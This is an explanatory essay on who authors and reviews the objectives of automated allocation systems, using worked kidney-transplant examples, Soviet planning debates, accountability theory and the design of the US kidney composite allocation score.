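# Who sets the values in automated allocation: human authorship of objectives and human review of decisions

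## What an allocation objective is and where people enter the decision

An allocation system is a set of rules, usually software, that decides who receives a scarce good or in what order. Transplant networks use such systems to rank patients for donated organs, homelessness services to choose which households get housing, and employment offices to choose which job seekers get a funded training course. Most societies have decided not to sell these goods to the highest bidder, but this varies from place to place. Das (2022) points out in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* that Iran has a market in kidneys.

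Institutions rationed scarce goods long before computers, by queue, lottery, rank or a committee's judgment of who needed them most. Unlike a committee, which can decide case by case without ever stating its aim, a program needs an objective exact enough to compute. Somebody has to supply that objective, and often somebody else reviews the program's recommendations before they affect a patient or claimant. People who study and regulate these systems disagree about whether the objective has to come from people who are accountable for it, and whether the reviewer protects anyone.

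### One kidney and two candidates

In a simple example, one donated kidney could go to either of two patients, A and B. Doctors have rated each patient from 0 to 1 on urgency, which is how badly the patient needs a transplant soon, and on expected survival, which is how long the patient is likely to live with the new kidney. A has 0.9 for urgency and 0.3 for survival, while B has 0.4 and 0.9. So A is in more danger, but B is likely to live longer with the kidney.

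To choose between them a computer needs an objective function, which is the formula that scores possible allocations so that the computer can pick the highest. A weighted average is the simplest kind. A weight is the number that says how much one consideration counts against the others. Call the weight on urgency w and let survival have the rest:

score = w × urgency + (1 − w) × expected survival

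A's score is 0.3 + 0.6w and B's is 0.9 − 0.5w. The scores are equal when 1.1w = 0.6, or w is about 0.545. A gets the kidney if w is above that, and B gets it if w is below.

| Weight on urgency | A's score | B's score | Kidney goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.60 | A |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | A |

Both patients stay the same from one row to the next. Two hospitals with the same test results and equally careful doctors could give the kidney to different people because they use different weights, and no further test on A or B would show which weight was right. The weight determines who gets the kidney when each candidate is ahead on one count. If one candidate is ahead on both, the data are enough to decide, because that candidate wins at every weight.

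The choice of weight reflects an old disagreement about fairness. Drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster, Das sets out three rules that institutions have long used: give the good to whoever is worst off without it, to whoever will be best off with it, or to whoever gains the most from it. American homelessness services mostly follow the greatest-need rule, some selective public schools the best-outcome rule, and battlefield medics the greatest-gain rule. In the kidney example, a weight of 1 on urgency gives the greatest-need rule and a weight of 0 gives the best-outcome rule. Equal weights give the greatest-gain rule if urgency means the patient's shortfall in welfare without a transplant and both ratings use the same scale. The kidney then raises A's welfare from 0.1 to 0.3 and B's from 0.6 to 0.9, so B gains more. Das does not rank the three rules. Transplant systems commonly put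 the sickest first, even though overall results might improve if surgeons operated earlier on healthier patients. Das's explanation is that people would otherwise feel society could abandon them.

An objective function can also score the whole outcome, including the welfare of the patient who doesn't get the kidney. With the same welfare numbers, giving the kidney to A leaves A at 0.3 and B at 0.6, and giving it to B leaves A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. B should get it if the aim is the largest total (1.0 against 0.9). A should get it if the aim is to make the worse-off patient as well off as possible (0.3 against 0.1). Economists sometimes multiply the numbers instead of adding them, which also favours A (0.18 against 0.09). So a hospital that has agreed on how to measure welfare still has to choose how to combine one person's welfare with another's.

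Real allocation systems combine several terms. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2021), which makes American transplant policy, describes a scheme in which candidates earn points on several attributes. Each attribute has its own weight, and the points add up to a composite allocation score. That score determines a candidate's place on the match run, the ranked list that the network's software produces for each donated organ.

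According to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (2022), the committees that build such a score have to decide how much weight to give each attribute and how to rate candidates on it. The rating scale can change who gets the kidney even when the weights stay the same. Suppose A can expect 6 years with the kidney and B 18, and the doctors divided those years by 20 to get ratings of 0.3 and 0.9. A committee might reasonably decide that ten years is enough for full marks. A's rating then rises to 0.6 and B's to 1, the tipping point falls from 0.545 to about 0.444, and at equal weights the kidney goes to A instead of B, by 0.75 to 0.70.

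A constraint is a condition that every allocation must meet, whatever its score. Some constraints are close to plain medical fact, such as a rule against transplanting an organ that the patient's body would reject. Others are value choices, as cut-offs often are. A cut-off draws a line on some measure and treats people on either side differently. If the hospital refuses anyone whose expected survival is below 0.35, A drops out on the original scale and B wins even when urgency has all the weight. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution* describes the same effect with geography. Under rules that sort candidates into zones around the donor's hospital, a candidate in a nearer zone stays ahead of one further out, no matter how much sicker the second becomes. If distance had a weight instead, enough extra urgency could overcome it. Constraints can also apply to a whole set of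 allocations at once. Das cites work on services for homeless young people in which a policy-maker writes the fairness conditions and the software looks for the most efficient allocation that meets them.

Designers cannot measure urgency or welfare directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. Liver programmes have used the MELD score, which measures the severity of liver disease. Homelessness services have used a vulnerability score, the VI-SPDAT, though Das notes concerns about its validity. Health economists count quality-adjusted life years. A proxy can be a poor measure of what designers care about even when every calculation made with it is correct. People can also game some proxies. Das mentions reports from Los Angeles of people misstating their circumstances to get a better score for housing.

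All of this work, including choosing weights, scales, constraints and cut-offs, is value specification. The value-holder is the person or body whose judgement about what matters determines the objective. This may be a minister, a panel of surgeons or a thousand people answering a survey.

### Setting, reviewing and checking afterwards

People enter the kidney decision at three points. Someone chooses the formula before any patient appears. Someone may look at the result for A and B before the operation. Afterwards, someone may hear a complaint from the patient who didn't get the kidney, or go through a year of results to see who has been getting kidneys.

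The objective setter is whoever has the authority to choose or change the objective function. The case reviewer sees the system's output on a single case and may accept or change it. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, draw the same line between a "strategic" and a "practical" decision-maker, and also model what happens when the two want different things. Their example is an employment service. An algorithm predicts each job seeker's chance of finding work and recommends who should get training, and a caseworker makes the final choice. The strategic decision-maker is the politician or official who picked the algorithm, and the paper writes that choice as a weighted sum:

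F = g + w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + …

Here g is the main goal, such as predicting employment well. Each ρ is a statistic about society that the official also cares about, for instance the change in unemployment among women, and each w is the weight on that statistic. The official wants the algorithm with the highest F. The caseworker sees one person, one prediction and one recommendation, but never F. The caseworker also sees things about that person that the data leave out.

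An override occurs when a case reviewer departs from the recommendation. Suppose the weight on urgency is 0.5, the software ranks B first, and the surgeon gives the kidney to A. The surgeon may have just learned that B has an infection, so the override corrects for information the software lacked. Or the surgeon may think that urgency deserves more than half the weight, so the override replaces the objective setter's judgement with the surgeon's own. The record could look the same in both cases. Neither override changes the formula, so the software will rank the next patient like B first again.

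Appeals and audits come later. The person who lost can appeal a single result, while an auditor examines many results and can find patterns that no single case would reveal, such as a cut-off that repeatedly excludes the same kind of patient. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists these as separate controls: an accessible way to appeal, a record and analysis of every override, and an independent audit that covers the operators as well as the software. Neither an appeal body nor an auditor can change the weights unless given that power.

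People can also advise on an automated allocation without setting its objective or reviewing cases, as Ofqual's external advisory group did in 2020. Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm that year to standardise school-leaving grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recounts that the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

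### In the loop or watching it

In the strict sense, a human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the term more loosely, as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and distinguishes this person from a human "on the loop", who oversees the process. Required approval and oversight lead to different outcomes when the person does nothing. If a surgeon is away from the desk, the kidney waits if the surgeon must approve the match, but goes to B if the surgeon only monitors the system and can step in.

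Usage varies enough to cause confusion. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a guide to trustworthy AI, counts both intervention during a system's design and monitoring of its operation as "on the loop", so a committee that sets weights and a technician who watches a screen would share a label. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) offer a more precise scheme from computability theory, the study of what machines can compute and with what help. The least involved arrangement is trivial monitoring, where the machine always reaches its answer without the person. The next is a single human action at the end, where the machine reduces the case to one question and the person's reply is the result. In the most involved arrangement, the machine can query the person several times and use each reply in what it does next. A surgeon who clicks "approve" performs a single action at the end, while one who answers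 the system's question about B's infection before it ranks anybody is closer to the most involved arrangement.

A person can formally approve a decision without having judged the case. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even where the system officially offers only support. The EDPS calls human involvement "meaningful" only when it improves the quality of decisions. Whether a given reviewer meets that standard has to be established with evidence, and what the law counts as human review is a separate question.

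How well human review works also depends on what the reviewer is there to do. Crootof and colleagues list several possible roles, including correcting errors or bias, protecting the dignity of the people affected, slowing the process down and giving others someone to hold accountable. A reviewer could do well at one of these and fail at another. A surgeon who explains to patient A why patient B came first may treat A with respect but have no way of noticing that the survival estimate was wrong.

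### Having values and answering for them

Everyone involved in the kidney decision has values, but the people accountable for it are those who must explain it to others who can question, sanction or replace them. Bovens's 2007 article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its actions, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be formal penalties, and the forum need not impose any. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information.

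This rules out some things that people often call accountability. A hospital that publishes its weight of 0.5 is being transparent, which helps a forum do its work but does not create one. A hospital that surveys the public before choosing the weight is consulting. Bovens classes consultation and participation as inputs to a policy, because they lack the justification, judgement and consequences that come afterwards. The people who answered the survey may well be the value-holders, since their answers fixed the weight, but A's family could not call any of them to explain it. The family could call on the hospital board that adopted the result, if a court or a health ministry would hear the complaint.

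Holding people accountable for their decisions does not make their values good. Das recalls the Seattle committee that decided in the 1960s who would get dialysis, and quotes the judgement that it relied heavily on social worth and, within that, on economic status. The members applied their own values, and requiring them to explain their choices would not by itself have made those choices fair.

### Three questions for any allocation system

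Das proposes four questions for designers, about how to define good outcomes, predict them, optimise for them under fairness constraints, and allow for the incentives a system creates. To find out who is responsible for what, three others are more direct:

1. Who set the objective?
2. How did their values become numbers?
3. What could the case reviewer change, and what did the reviewer in fact change?

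The objective should be set by a person or body with the authority to change it. Sometimes the formal author and the real one differ, as when a board approves a formula whose scales and cut-offs came from a statistician's working file.

A committee may debate until it agrees on the numerical weight to give a value, or researchers may estimate the weight from a survey or from people's past choices. Each method has steps where people can make a judgement without intending to, such as setting the ten-year scale in the kidney example.

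The question about the reviewer has two parts, what the reviewer could change and what the reviewer did change, because a reviewer may never use a power they have on paper. The EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier research for judging the first part: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. The best evidence for the second is a log of overrides, read together with an independent check on which recommendations were wrong. The check is needed because an override rate near zero could mean that the recommendations were sound or that the reviewer approved everything without looking.

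## Planned economies and the argument that an objective needs a human author

In the middle of the twentieth century, a group of Soviet mathematicians and economists hoped to compute what every factory should make and where the goods should go. This would have been the largest allocation system anyone has seriously proposed, and no government came close to running one like it. The proposal is still a good test of who has to set an objective, because the planners needed to write down exactly what they meant to maximise, however fast their computers were.

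### Kantorovich's given assortment

Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician, helped found linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the objective function and the constraints are all linear. Linear means that every unit of a product uses the same resources and adds the same amount to the objective, so the ten-thousandth towel takes as much cotton as the first. The objective function is then a weighted sum of the amounts produced.

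Suppose a factory makes towels and diapers. A towel takes 2 units of cotton and 1 minute of machine time, and a diaper takes 1 unit of cotton and 2 minutes. The factory has 720 units of cotton and 840 minutes. If it makes t towels and d diapers, the problem is to

maximise p × t + d

while 2t + d ≤ 720 (cotton) and t + 2d ≤ 840 (machine time)

where p is the weight on a towel, counted in diapers. The best plan depends on p:

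| Weight on a towel | Towels | Diapers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 420 |
| Between 0.5 and 2 | 200 | 320 |
| Above 2 | 360 | 0 |

Engineers can weigh the cotton and time the machines, but nothing they measure in the factory will give them p.

Kantorovich had a way of avoiding p, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) describes in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, an essay on Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*. The planners fix a "given assortment", the ratio in which they want the goods, and the computer finds the largest output in that ratio without using p. If they ask for three diapers to every towel, the factory can make 120 towels and 360 diapers before it runs out of machine time, and if they ask for equal numbers, it can make 240 of each before it runs out of cotton.

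Shalizi objects that somebody still has to decide the ratio. In the factory example, each ratio implies a relative value for towels and diapers. The plan with three diapers to a towel gets the top score in the weighted formula only if a towel counts for exactly half a diaper, and the plan with equal numbers gets it only if a towel counts for two. A planner who switches from the first ratio to the second has quadrupled the implied value of a towel, perhaps without thinking of the change as a valuation. Fixing the output and minimising the resources doesn't avoid the problem, because planners would then need to say how much skilled sewing time is worth against cotton or clean water.

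### What the planners would still have to decide

A private firm can, at least in principle, use profit as its objective, comparing towels with diapers by the profit on each. Shalizi explains why planners of a whole economy can't do the same and still have to decide what to maximise. They set the prices of consumer goods themselves, so any profit figure would reflect their own earlier choices. Profit is also a claim on goods that other people produce, and it makes no sense for an entire economy to maximise its claims on itself.

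So the planners need preferences of their own, but nobody has preferences over everything an economy produces. The economist Alec Nove counted about 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union of 1983, down to types of ball bearing. To plan transport correctly, planners would also have to treat a coat in Smolensk and the same coat in Moscow as different goods. Any one person, including a dictator, would have to make up most of the weights or generate them by some arbitrary rule.

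Computing such a plan would also have been very hard. The time needed grows roughly as the number of goods to the power of 3.5, according to the best guarantees Shalizi could cite. A program that handled 12 million goods in one second would need about a thousand years to plan for the same goods in a thousand places. Better machines and methods could shorten that time, but the weights would be just as arbitrary.

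People's preferences also conflict, and no voting method reconciles them to everyone's satisfaction. Citizens could debate a plan, but they cannot keep track of millions of quantities, so in practice they would vote on a summary and officials would fill in the details. Shalizi finds this last step the most troubling because it requires value judgements, as choosing the summary does. The ten-year survival scale in the kidney example was one such detail.

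Even a plan that everyone accepted would disappoint people, because they can only guess beforehand what they will want and what getting it will be like. They would need some regular way to report back.

These difficulties apply to narrower systems to varying degrees. Shalizi accepts that planning works within limited domains, and credits this to profit, which gives firms a clear, narrow objective. A transplant network's domain is far smaller than an economy, and a committee can form real opinions about half a dozen attributes of a patient, so the problem of missing preferences largely disappears. But the network can't use profit as its objective. Its members, doctors and patients still disagree, and its staff still fill in details.

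### A planner with unlimited computing

In *Max*, the legal scholar Edward Parson (2020) sets aside the computing problem by imagining an AI system, Max, that can solve any well-specified optimisation the economy requires. Parson rejects having Max order firms to produce set quantities, because the people carrying out the orders would still have the bad incentives that crippled real planning. Parson prefers a version in which people trade as they like and Max adds a tax or subsidy to each transaction to correct for harms such as pollution and for the power of large firms.

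If Max made only those corrections, it might not need an explicit definition of what makes society better off. It would need one once it considered who the buyer and seller were, for instance by leaving more of the gain from a trade with the poorer of the two. Parson suggests that four numbers could approximate this definition: how much to favour the worse off, how much to discount the future, how cautious to be about risk, and how to weigh material consumption against things like a healthy environment.

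The weight given to the worse off can determine which of the two patients gets the kidney. Patients A and B have welfare levels of 0.3 and 0.6 if A gets it, and 0.1 and 0.9 if B does. One standard formula raises each person's welfare to the power 1 − e and adds the results, where e, between 0 and 1, is the aversion to inequality. At e = 0, the formula gives total welfare, which is higher if B gets the kidney. At e = 0.5, the sums are 1.32 if A gets it and 1.26 if B does, so A gets it. The switch comes at an e of about 0.3, and Max cannot work out which side of that value to choose by using more computing power.

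Parson therefore turns to democratic methods, all of which put people in charge of the four numbers. A legislature could enact the numbers and revise them from time to time, parties could campaign on them, or juries of randomly chosen citizens could set them. An expert agency might also set them under aims that a legislature had laid down.

The proposal is attractive because four numbers are few enough to argue about in public. They are also the kind of summary that worried Shalizi. Parson concedes that many opaque technical steps lie between the four numbers and Max's effect on a given price, and that plenty of people would like to influence those steps quietly. Anyone who could bias Max even slightly would gain enormous wealth or power, and Max's apparent neutrality might hide the bias. Parson can recommend only vigilance, transparency and a way for people to seek redress.

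### The argument in four premises

The case for a human author can be set out as follows:

1. An optimiser needs an objective.
2. Where goods conflict, the weights in the objective express values.
3. Whoever imposes values on other people must answer for them.
4. At present only people and their institutions can answer in this way.

It follows that people who can answer for an objective must set it, or at least adopt it as their own.

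Premise 1 is close to a definition. The factory illustrates premise 2. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, find value choices well beyond the weights. In one of their examples, a city that needs public transport can either hire private companies that maximise profit subject to a minimum level of service for poor districts, or run an agency that maximises access subject to a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and cost, but they can produce very different bus networks. An optimiser usually does no more than a constraint requires, so a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats will tend to build the minimum number.

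The choice of what to optimise over matters too. A model that treats a regulatory fine as a single dollar figure leaves out who sets fines and whether they should. Laufer and colleagues also warn against taking "optimal" to mean justified. Replacing "maximise" with "minimise" makes the worst decision the optimal one, and an analyst can make any decision optimal by choosing a suitable objective and a short enough list of options.

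Premises 1 and 2 show only that values have to come from somewhere. The factory's p could come from a minister, last year's prices, a random number generator or a language model, and the program would run equally well with any of them. The mathematics doesn't require a human, so that requirement has to come from the other two premises.

Premise 3 is a moral claim. Someone who uses an optimiser to plan their own meals owes nobody an explanation, but a hospital that turns patient A away because of a weight of 0.5 has made a decision for A. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) argues that automated decisions have winners and losers, and that AI is usually controversial because people dispute the objective, even when the system achieves it. Kasy goes further than premise 3 by arguing that the people affected should have a say in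 choosing the objective as well as an explanation afterwards.

A reader who cares only about results could reject premise 3 and ask which system saves the most lives. But saving the most lives is a contestable aim, and a patient who loses by it might reasonably prefer that the sickest go first. This reader also has a reason to want answerability. If plans disappoint in ways their designers can't foresee, as Shalizi argues, the designers need to hear from the people who live with those plans.

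Premise 4 is a claim about the present and could become false. Software can already meet part of what accountability requires by producing explanations and responding to questions. It is much harder to say what would count as a consequence for the software, because a fine or a dismissal falls on the organisation that runs it. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine does harm that its makers could not foresee and its users could not control, so it seems unfair to blame anyone. If a machine chose its own objective for allocating organs, the gap would affect every patient on the list.

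LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, supports premise 4 with a different argument. LaCroix argues that an AI system has no inherent values, because its objective is programmed, and that whether it is "aligned" always depends on whom it is aligned with. Even if its operators specify the objective perfectly and can observe everything the system does, it may still serve one group at the expense of another. It is then up to institutions to decide which group's interests should count.

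An objective can have a human author even if no one worked out its weights by hand. A hospital board could adopt weights that a program had proposed, as long as its members understood them well enough to defend them and had the power to change them. If the members approved the weights without understanding them, the board would be the author in name only. The conclusion also does not depend on people having better values than machines.

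### Letting data or an AI supply the values

An alternative is to learn the objective from data. Researchers have used people's choices to fit objectives for distributing donated food and matching kidneys to patients, without anyone having to specify the weights. The values then come from the people who made those choices, but someone still decides whose choices to collect, what to ask them, and how to combine conflicting answers.

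Someone also decides what the system should learn to predict, and that choice can do a lot of damage. Laufer and colleagues describe a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that helps distribute health services. It scores about 200 million Americans a year. Its designers chose to train it to predict patients' future costs, as a proxy for how much care they would need. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so their costs understated their needs, and the algorithm recommended too few of them for extra help.

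Choices are an imperfect guide to values in any case, since people buy things that harm them, fail to save, and regret it. Parson would have each person's AI assistant develop a considered view of that person's interests by asking questions as well as watching. This might help, but the assistant's designers would have to decide when to trust what people do and when to trust what they say, and could easily end up telling them how to live. Learning from data is therefore one way to specify values, and whoever sets the objective still has to explain how it was done.

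A bolder suggestion is that an AI system might have good values of its own. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, raised a version of this in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He stressed his uncertainty, but imagined that in part of a future economy, AI systems aligned with human values might give out resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) replies in *All Watched Over* that this looks rather like a benevolent dictator, and compares the systems to parents who look after their children's material needs and decide what to reward.

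Barak argues that a model's personality, however good, is no substitute for a democratic process. Barak credits the long survival of the United States to checks and balances, since few of its presidents were exceptionally virtuous. An AI with excellent values would satisfy premises 1 and 2 but not premise 3. The same objection applies to a wise and kind human ruler whom nobody can question or remove, and Barak also applies it to governments and AI companies.

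Defenders of Amodei's idea could answer that people might vote to hand over the job and keep the power to take it back. That would partly meet premise 3, but then the voters and their representatives would be answerable for the arrangement, and the AI would be working for them. It would protect people only to the extent that they could still judge the system's choices and realistically take the job back. Barak worries about this because people may find it hard to resist handing over more control for economic or military advantage.

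A present-day language model's values also have human authors. Kasy describes its training as maximising a weighted combination of how well it predicts text and how highly people rate it under criteria the company has set. Researchers have begun to test how such models allocate scarce goods. Whatever the models choose, a hospital that relied on one would be relying on the judgement of whoever wrote the rating criteria, perhaps without knowing it.

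### Markets and coin tosses

Markets seem to show that a society can allocate goods with no author. Nobody decides how many towels a country should make, and prices adjust until buyers and sellers agree. Shalizi thinks highly of one part of this, the feedback from what sells and what doesn't. He argues that it spreads through the economy without anyone having to track it, and that nobody has proposed a substitute as rich or as easy to use.

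But a market reflects people's needs only as far as they can pay. If two patients bid for a kidney, the richer one can win even if the other needs it more. Shalizi says this is as much an implicit choice of values as giving planners an objective function, and that at the extreme people starve because richer customers will pay more for the food. The problem is the combination of markets and gross inequality. If everyone had roughly the same amount to spend, prices would be a much better signal of what people need.

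Parson finds that economists make two further assumptions when they claim that competitive markets produce the best outcome for society. They assume that people's purchases reveal what is good for them, and that "best" means only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. An outcome in which one person owns nearly everything can meet that definition. So a government that leaves a good to the market has chosen a rule that gives heavy weight to ability to pay. Legislators can be held responsible for that choice, just as they can for banning the sale of organs.

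Even a coin toss may not keep values out of a decision. The philosopher Zina Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, discusses random choice for scientists whose evidence doesn't settle a question. Some philosophers say that values must then fill the gap. Others, including Gregor Betz, give the "randomizer reply" that the scientist could always roll a die. P. D. Magnus answers that the decision to roll it depends on values. If you toss a coin between two restaurants, for example, you do so because you want lunch and don't want to spend long choosing.

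Ward shows that the two sides often mean different things by "value-laden". The term has at least four senses, and a coin toss fares differently under each. Applied to the kidney, they come out like this:

| Sense | The choice is value-laden if | Does a coin toss avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objectual | it affects something people value | No, one patient still goes without |
| Motivational | values moved someone to pick that patient | Yes |
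| Causal | someone's values influenced the choice | Only if values played no part in the decision to toss |
| Rational | values justify the choice | Yes, but only by giving up on justifying the result |

A hospital that tossed a coin could truthfully tell A's family that nobody had preferred B. It would still have chosen to hold a lottery, decided who was in it and set the odds. The odds in a lottery, like the weights in a formula, determine how much a consideration counts. Even odds give no weight to A's greater urgency, and the hospital could have given A a 60% chance instead. Ward leaves open whether a random choice inherits the values behind the method. The argument for a human author doesn't depend on settling that question, because the hospital can answer for choosing the method. It might have a good justification, such as that equal chances are fair when the doctors cannot agree on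 anything better.

### Committees and those who control the inputs

Premise 4 is open to the objection that committees blur responsibility as thoroughly as machines do. Each member can say that the others wanted the decision, the chair can point to expert advice, and many members may have left by the time anyone complains. Shalizi expects planners who have no good way to settle their preferences to do so through internal bargaining, arbitrariness and favouritism, as Spufford depicts Soviet planners doing.

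A written objective can even improve on this. Parson notes that moving a decision to an AI system forces people to spell out trade-offs that they could otherwise leave vague. A patient can challenge a published weight of 0.5 much more easily than a panel's unspoken leanings. However, a formula doesn't show why its designers left something out. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, a shirt company minimises the cost of its textiles and ends up buying from a factory with dangerous conditions. The model would look the same whether its designers had carelessly overlooked working conditions or deliberately left them out, so an investigator would have to question people and read their records.

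The objection is right that putting people in charge does not by itself make anyone accountable. But people can make a committee more accountable by requiring it to record its votes, give its reasons and answer to a court or a parliament, and by replacing its members. With a machine, they have to do this through the people who run it. Premise 4 depends only on this difference. The objection still means that "a committee approved it" is a poor answer to the question of who set the objective unless someone can make the committee explain itself.

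The people with formal authority may also have little real control. Kasy argues that whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy behind AI systems decides their objectives in practice. Giving individuals rights over their own data does little to change this, because patterns across many people's records can cause harm even when each person's choice to share was reasonable. In Kasy's example, a health insurer learns to predict a disease from the records of people who agreed to share them, under strong privacy protection. It can then refuse cover to everyone who fits the pattern, including people who never shared anything.

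Kasy's remedy is to have the people affected decide collectively. A randomly chosen, representative group could meet regularly, learn about the system and make decisions, as a jury does. Another possibility is "liquid democracy", in which everyone may vote on an issue or pass their vote to someone they trust. Kasy is optimistic that such groups could cope because, although the technical details of AI are complicated, the idea that it maximises a measurable objective is simple. That may be too optimistic when the important choices are about scales and cut-offs. Kasy's account of who holds power fits private platforms best. In a public system such as organ allocation, an official body usually has the authority to set the objective, though it may depend heavily on the few analysts who understand the model.

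### Goods that no weight can rank

The philosopher Ruth Chang would object to weights themselves. If a formula gives each option a single number, one option must score higher than, lower than, or the same as another. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says that this suits lengths and physical weights but not values. Two options can also be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal.

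The usual argument for parity relies on a small improvement. Suppose the doctors know everything relevant about A and B and still find neither the better candidate. If the two were exactly equal, a slight rise in B's expected survival, from 0.90 to 0.92, should make B the better candidate. But many people would find the choice as hard as before, which suggests that the two were never equal. A single weight cannot reproduce this, because at the tipping point of about 0.545 the scores tie, and any improvement to B breaks the tie.

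Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) point out that parity, unlike equality, is not transitive. For example, A can be on a par with both B and an improved version of B, even though the improved version is better than B. They argue that this makes parity especially hard for robots to handle.

A hospital could meet part of the objection by using a range of weights. The weight on urgency could run from 0.5 to 0.6, with the software ranking one candidate above another only if that candidate scores higher at every weight in the range. B wins at 0.5 and A wins at 0.6, so the software reports no ranking between them. It still reports none between A and the slightly improved B, though it ranks the improved B above the original. A person then has to decide. Chang favours designs along these lines, in which the machine detects a hard choice and a person makes it. Setting the ends of the range is still a value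 choice, which the hospital would have to justify as it did a single weight.

According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang says that people facing a hard choice either commit or drift. People who commit put themselves behind some feature of an option, which makes that option more valuable than it was, while people who drift choose an option without standing behind it. Chang holds that machines can never make such commitments, and Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that fully autonomous robots lack the power to do so.

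If Chang is right, there is a reason for human authorship that does not depend on accountability and would hold even if premise 4 became false. Other philosophers disagree and attribute hard choices to ignorance or vague concepts. On their account, the range from 0.5 to 0.6 is just a margin of error.

Parity would also change the objective setter's job, because no one could fully specify the objective in advance. Some cases would have to come back to a person. If surgeons settled them one at a time, two patients with the same numbers could fare differently depending on who was on duty. A committee could instead commit publicly to one rule for all similar cases. One question it could settle this way, from Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, is whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. A transplant network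 faces that question in every match run, and it can state and defend its position in its published policy.

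## American kidneys: turning opinions into weights

American kidney policy sorts patients into classes, and the order of the classes depends on the kidney. The network gives each kidney a percentage score called the kidney donor profile index (KDPI), and a low score means the kidney should last a long time. According to OPTN, kidneys with a KDPI of 20% or less go first to patients whose immune systems would reject nearly every donor's organ. Next come three groups whose hospitals must be within a set distance of the donor's: people who once donated an organ, then children, then patients who are losing their last means of dialysis. Waiting time helps determine the order within a class, but no patient can move ahead of anyone in a higher class.

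The network's board decided in December 2018 to replace the classes with a single score for every organ, according to OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*. The network calls this approach "continuous distribution."

Rules made of classes also have weights, though unwritten ones. Analysts can estimate them by finding the weighted formula that best reproduces the rules' rankings, a method economists call revealed preference analysis. *The Continuous Distribution Model* (Farr, 2022), a talk by a member of the network's board, reports that the distance between donor and recipient carried an estimated 81% of the score under the earlier lung rules. When the network later asked people in the field what they wanted, they instead gave the least emphasis to placing organs efficiently, which the network measures mainly by distance.

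### The composite allocation score

The kidney and pancreas committees, which draft the policy, did not start with a free hand. The score has to comply with the National Organ Transplant Act and a federal regulation known as the Final Rule, which allows distance to count only as far as necessary, for instance to stop organs going to waste. The committees chose five goals and ten attributes for kidneys, and gave each attribute a rating scale. Larkin and White (2022), in *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, describe the first full draft:

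| Goal | Attribute | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Losing access to dialysis | 1 if yes, 0 if no |
| Post-transplant survival | Tissue match (HLA-DR) | 1 for no mismatches, 0.7 for one, 0 for two |
| Post-transplant survival | Fit between the kidney's and the patient's expected longevity | Sliding scale from 0 to 1 |
| Candidate biology | Blood type | Higher for types that find fewer compatible donors |
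| Candidate biology | Share of donors the patient's immune system would reject | Steep curve from 0 to 1 |
| Patient access | Prior living donor | 1 if yes, 0 if no |
| Patient access | Under 18 when registered | 1 if yes, 0 if no |
| Patient access | Needs a kidney after a liver transplant | 1 if yes, 0 if no |
| Patient access | Waiting time | 0.1 for each year, with no ceiling |
| Placement efficiency | Distance from the donor's hospital | 1 up to 50 nautical miles, 0.85 at 250, 0.25 at 500, 0 at 5,181 |

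A patient's composite allocation score is then

score = sum over all attributes of (weight × rating × donor modifier)

The donor modifier adjusts an attribute to suit the kidney. Patients who need a kidney after a liver transplant get no priority for the longest-lasting kidneys, so their modifier is 0 when the KDPI is 20% or less and 1 when it is higher.

Some of these scales contain large choices. The longevity scale used the patient's estimated post-transplant survival score, or EPTS, on which a low percentage means a long expected life with the kidney:

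rating = 0.5 + 2 × (EPTS − 0.5) × (KDPI − 0.5)

with both percentages written as fractions. The best possible kidney gives a rating of 1 to the patient with the longest expected survival and 0 to the patient with the shortest. For the worst kidney the two ratings swap, and a kidney exactly in the middle gives everyone 0.5. So the formula steers the kidneys that will last longest towards the patients who will live longest, and the others towards older and sicker people.

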